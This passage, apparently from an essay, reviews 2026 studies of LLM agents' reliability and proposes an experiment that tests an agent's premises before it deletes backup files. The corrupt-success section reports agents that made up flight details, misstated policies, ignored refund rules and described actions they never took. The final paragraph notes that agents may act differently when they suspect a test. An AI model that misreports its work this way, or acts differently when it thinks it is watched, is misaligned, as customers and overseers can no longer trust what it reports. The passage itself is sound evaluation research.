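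Xu, Han and colleagues made one comparison that is especially relevant to the frozen status page. They altered tools in different ways and measured the effect on a single model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool lowered success by about 5 percentage points, adding a fake one lowered it by about 4, and falsifying a tool's description lowered it by 21. A plausible explanation is that an agent gets an error when it calls a missing tool, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that its premise about the tool is wrong. There were only about 20 cases of each kind, so the exact figures don't mean much.

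They also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. It did not suspect in any of the 30 that somebody had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the end.

Xu, Han and colleagues chose these cases after each model had attempted each version of a task only once. Agents often get different results when they repeat an unaltered task, so some of the 30 failures may have been bad luck that had little to do with the alteration. The 13 cases with a false value are more reliable evidence, because the value appears in the agent's own working.

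A third study, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), used a game instead of office work. Five models had to explore a grid, collect three pieces of a key and leave by a door. They saw only the squares around them, sometimes incorrectly. The rules changed every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's moves became less reliable. The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest, and the leading model changed with the size of the grid. But there were only 50 games for each size, so the gaps between the leading models could easily be chance. The main results also included no undisturbed games for comparison, so they don't show how much the disturbances lowered the success rate.

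An agent could spend energy to look further or to reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did most of this in the first few steps and hardly any afterwards, although the world kept changing. This may sometimes have been sensible, since it saved energy. But an agent that checks its premises only at the start later relies on old checks, as the backup agent would if it read the status in the morning and deleted the files at night.

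### Why does the same agent succeed once and fail the next time?

Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might solve a third of its tasks every time and the rest never, while the other solves every task one time in three. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied this using published records from Toolathlon, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the model-task pairs, 65.0% failed all three times, 12.5% succeeded all three times, and 22.5% (515 pairs) had mixed results. Within each mixed pair, the model and task were the same, so neither a lack of ability nor a harder task could explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

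Lee compared the tools that the agents used. For each task, the "canonical" set consists of the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of tools in either:

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

where T is the set of tools in the run and C is the canonical set. If C has five tools, a run that uses four of them and one other scores 4/6, or 0.67. A run that uses all five and one other scores 0.83.

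Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. This is less than the difference one tool makes in the example, and Lee estimates that it corresponds to an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of success. The difference was too small to detect in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

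Lee takes this to show that drifting away from the usual tools *causes* agents to fail. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks, but agents could also drift because their runs are already going wrong. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes a file is up to date, its calculations may stop making sense several steps later, and it may then try unusual tools in response. This would also explain why the difference appears so late. Lee accepts that something else about a run could affect both which tools the agent uses and whether it succeeds, and proposes testing this by branching runs partway through.

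The suggested remedy is to restart the third of runs that have strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark. Lee calculates that this would raise success among those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody had tried it. An operator wouldn't know when a run was three-quarters finished, and restarting doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the files.

The study measures consistency across runs and looks for one cause of inconsistency. Its results are not evidence about an agent's premises, because agents can use the same tools while relying on very different premises. For example, a backup agent that queries a status page and then deletes the originals uses the same two tools whether the page is live or frozen.

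### Successes that rest on faulty steps

An agent can also reach the right result after going wrong along the way. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, checked every tool call in a run, not only the final result. A call is valid if the tool exists, the inputs have the right form, anything they refer to is available, and the system's current state allows the call. They tested three models, each with four agent designs, on 564 tasks from three benchmarks, for a total of 6,768 runs.

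In one design, the agent wrote a plan and then followed it. In another, a model also checked the plan before the agent acted. The table gives the results for 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tasks that take several tool calls.

| Model | Unchecked plan: success | Unchecked plan: every call valid | Checked plan: success | Checked plan: every call valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 47% | 94% | 94% |
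| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 35% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 74% | 5% | 79% | 88% |

With GPT-5.4, the two designs look identical if we count only successes, although more than half of the runs with an unchecked plan contained an invalid call. With Llama-4 Maverick, the agent with the unchecked plan succeeded 148 times, and 138 of those successes came after an invalid call. We can split the success rate into two parts,

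Pr(success) = qs + (1 − q)r,

where q is the share of runs in which every call was valid, s is the success rate in those runs, and r is the success rate in the others. For Llama-4 Maverick, q is 0.05, s is 1 and r is about 0.73, so almost all of the 74% came from recovering after a mistake.

Checking the plan first didn't always help. On a second benchmark, GPT-5.4 made far fewer invalid calls with a checked plan but succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 69% without one. In a third setting, where agents served airline and retail customers, checking had no consistent advantage. One version of the check raised the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, well within the range of chance, and added almost three minutes to each task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date quickly when a customer can change the situation.

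The study comes closest to testing whether certain premises were true in the run that took place. Valid calls are not the same as any of the four quantities, and the study can't measure consistency either, because each agent attempted each task only once. An agent that tries to delete a contact without the right identifier has assumed something false, and the system rejects the call. The agent can then look up the identifier and try again, but this correction depends on the system rejecting the call. The most harmful false premises can leave every call valid. If the backup agent wrongly believes that the backup is complete, its command to delete the originals is valid, and the system will carry it out.

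Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for other kinds of faults. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on airline and retail tasks, and used GPT-5 to judge each run against six conditions. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes, answer every question, and have done what it told the customer it had done. They called a run a *corrupt success* if it reached the right result but broke any of these conditions.

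Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-5 completed 79% of the retail tasks, but only 58% if we leave out corrupt successes. It completed 58% of them in all four attempts, but only 24% if every attempt also had to meet all six conditions. The ranking of the models could change too. Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks by the ordinary count but lost by the stricter one.

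GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of other models, which could have biased its verdicts. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases that it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of them. This suggests that most of the faults it found were real, but the review couldn't show how many it had missed.

Some corrupt successes closely resemble beliefs that are true by luck. Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated a refund, and in some of those runs the booking still ended up correct. In a few cases the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the agent never carried it out, and the benchmark counted the run as a success by accident. In such cases the agent got the right result but could easily have got a wrong one by working in the same way.

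Many of the other faults don't involve luck. An agent that knowingly ignores a refund rule has done something wrong, but its premises needn't be false or lucky. An agent that misstates a policy in passing may have made a mistake that didn't affect the result. The 27–78% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents succeed by luck. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect an agent that reaches a correct output by bad reasoning. It therefore misses cases of lucky success with no other fault, in which the agent follows every rule, reports the page accurately and happens to be right about the backup.

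### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of the studies reported here measures the safety of individual premises, partly because they mostly keep the facts fixed and change the information that reaches the model. Zheng and colleagues alter the tool's output but keep the original answer, and Xu, Han and colleagues alter the instructions but keep the original goal. Such tests can show whether bad information easily leads an agent to a false premise, which is part of what globalised safety requires. But testers have to change the facts to detect luck of the frozen-page kind, which depends on how easily the backup could have failed.

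A better experiment would start by having the agent list its premises before any action that is hard to undo. The list would be incomplete, as the case of the 48,000 deleted files suggests, so testers would add to it by asking what would have to be false for the action to do harm. They would also have to check whether the agent relied on each premise, for example by replaying the run with added evidence against it, as Anthropic did.

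The testers would then set the facts and the evidence separately. With the backup agent, this gives four basic cases.

| | Fresh report of a complete backup | Frozen page showing "complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Backup complete | True premise, good grounds | True premise, poor grounds |
| Backup incomplete | False premise, good grounds | False premise, poor grounds |

Comparing the columns shows whether the agent responds to the quality of its grounds, for example by noticing the age of the page and querying the service again. Comparing the rows shows what happens to the files, but it can't measure the agent's skill, because the agent reads the same text in both rows. To test the agent and its tools together, the testers also need runs in which they make the backup fail and don't control what the real tools report.

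Making the backup fail on purpose also saves a lot of time. If 1% of backups fail, a tool stuck on "complete" misleads the agent on 1% of nights. In 100 ordinary runs, there is a 37% chance that no backup will fail and the tool will look perfect. If the testers cause 20 failures, the stuck tool will miss all 20, while a tool that catches 90% of failures will miss about two. The testers can then use the tool's results and the service's real failure rate to work out how often a "complete" report would be true in normal use. Somebody has to choose the failure rate and the range of nearby cases, and should do so before seeing any results.

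Each premise would have four scores. The first is whether it was true in an ordinary run, and the second is the agent's stated confidence in it. Raters would supply the third by judging the agent's grounds from what it had read, without knowing whether the premise was true. The fourth is safety, the share of nearby cases in which the premise was true, counting only cases where the agent held it.

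To avoid circularity, the testers would measure success on a separate set of tasks in which failures had other causes. A task would count as a success if the agent freed the disk without losing any files. The testers would then fit an equation such as

logit Pr(success) = a + b₁(truth) + b₂(confidence) + b₃(grounds) + b₄(safety),

where each b shows how much one score adds when the other three stay the same. They would fit it with and without the last term, and see which version better forecast the results for agents and tasks that they hadn't used in the fitting.

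"Truth" here must mean truth in the earlier, ordinary run, which is what an operator would know before using the agent somewhere new. If the testers instead used the truth of the corresponding premise in the new task, safety would add little to an explanation of the plan's success, since a true premise is most of what the plan needs to work.

If adding safety to the raters' judgement of the grounds improved the forecasts, an operator would have a good reason to pay for runs with deliberate failures. If not, it would be enough to look at what the agent had read. The grounds might also add nothing once safety was included, in which case records of them would do little to predict success but could still help to assign blame.

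The hardest part would be finding enough cases in which the scores disagree. Good grounds and safe premises usually go together, and if they always did, no equation could separate their effects. The testers would have to include agents with reliable cues that they can't explain, and tools with excellent records that have recently started to fail. Ten models, each with four sets of tools and 25 premises per set, would give 1,000 premises. Testing each premise 40 times would take 40,000 runs, about six times as many as Rezaeian and colleagues did.

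The agents would also have to believe that the tasks are real. An agent that suspects its tools are fake may delete files that it would check more carefully on a real server, and its premises in the test would then differ from its premises in use. Running the experiment on real disks, with real backup software and files that nobody needs, would reduce this risk.
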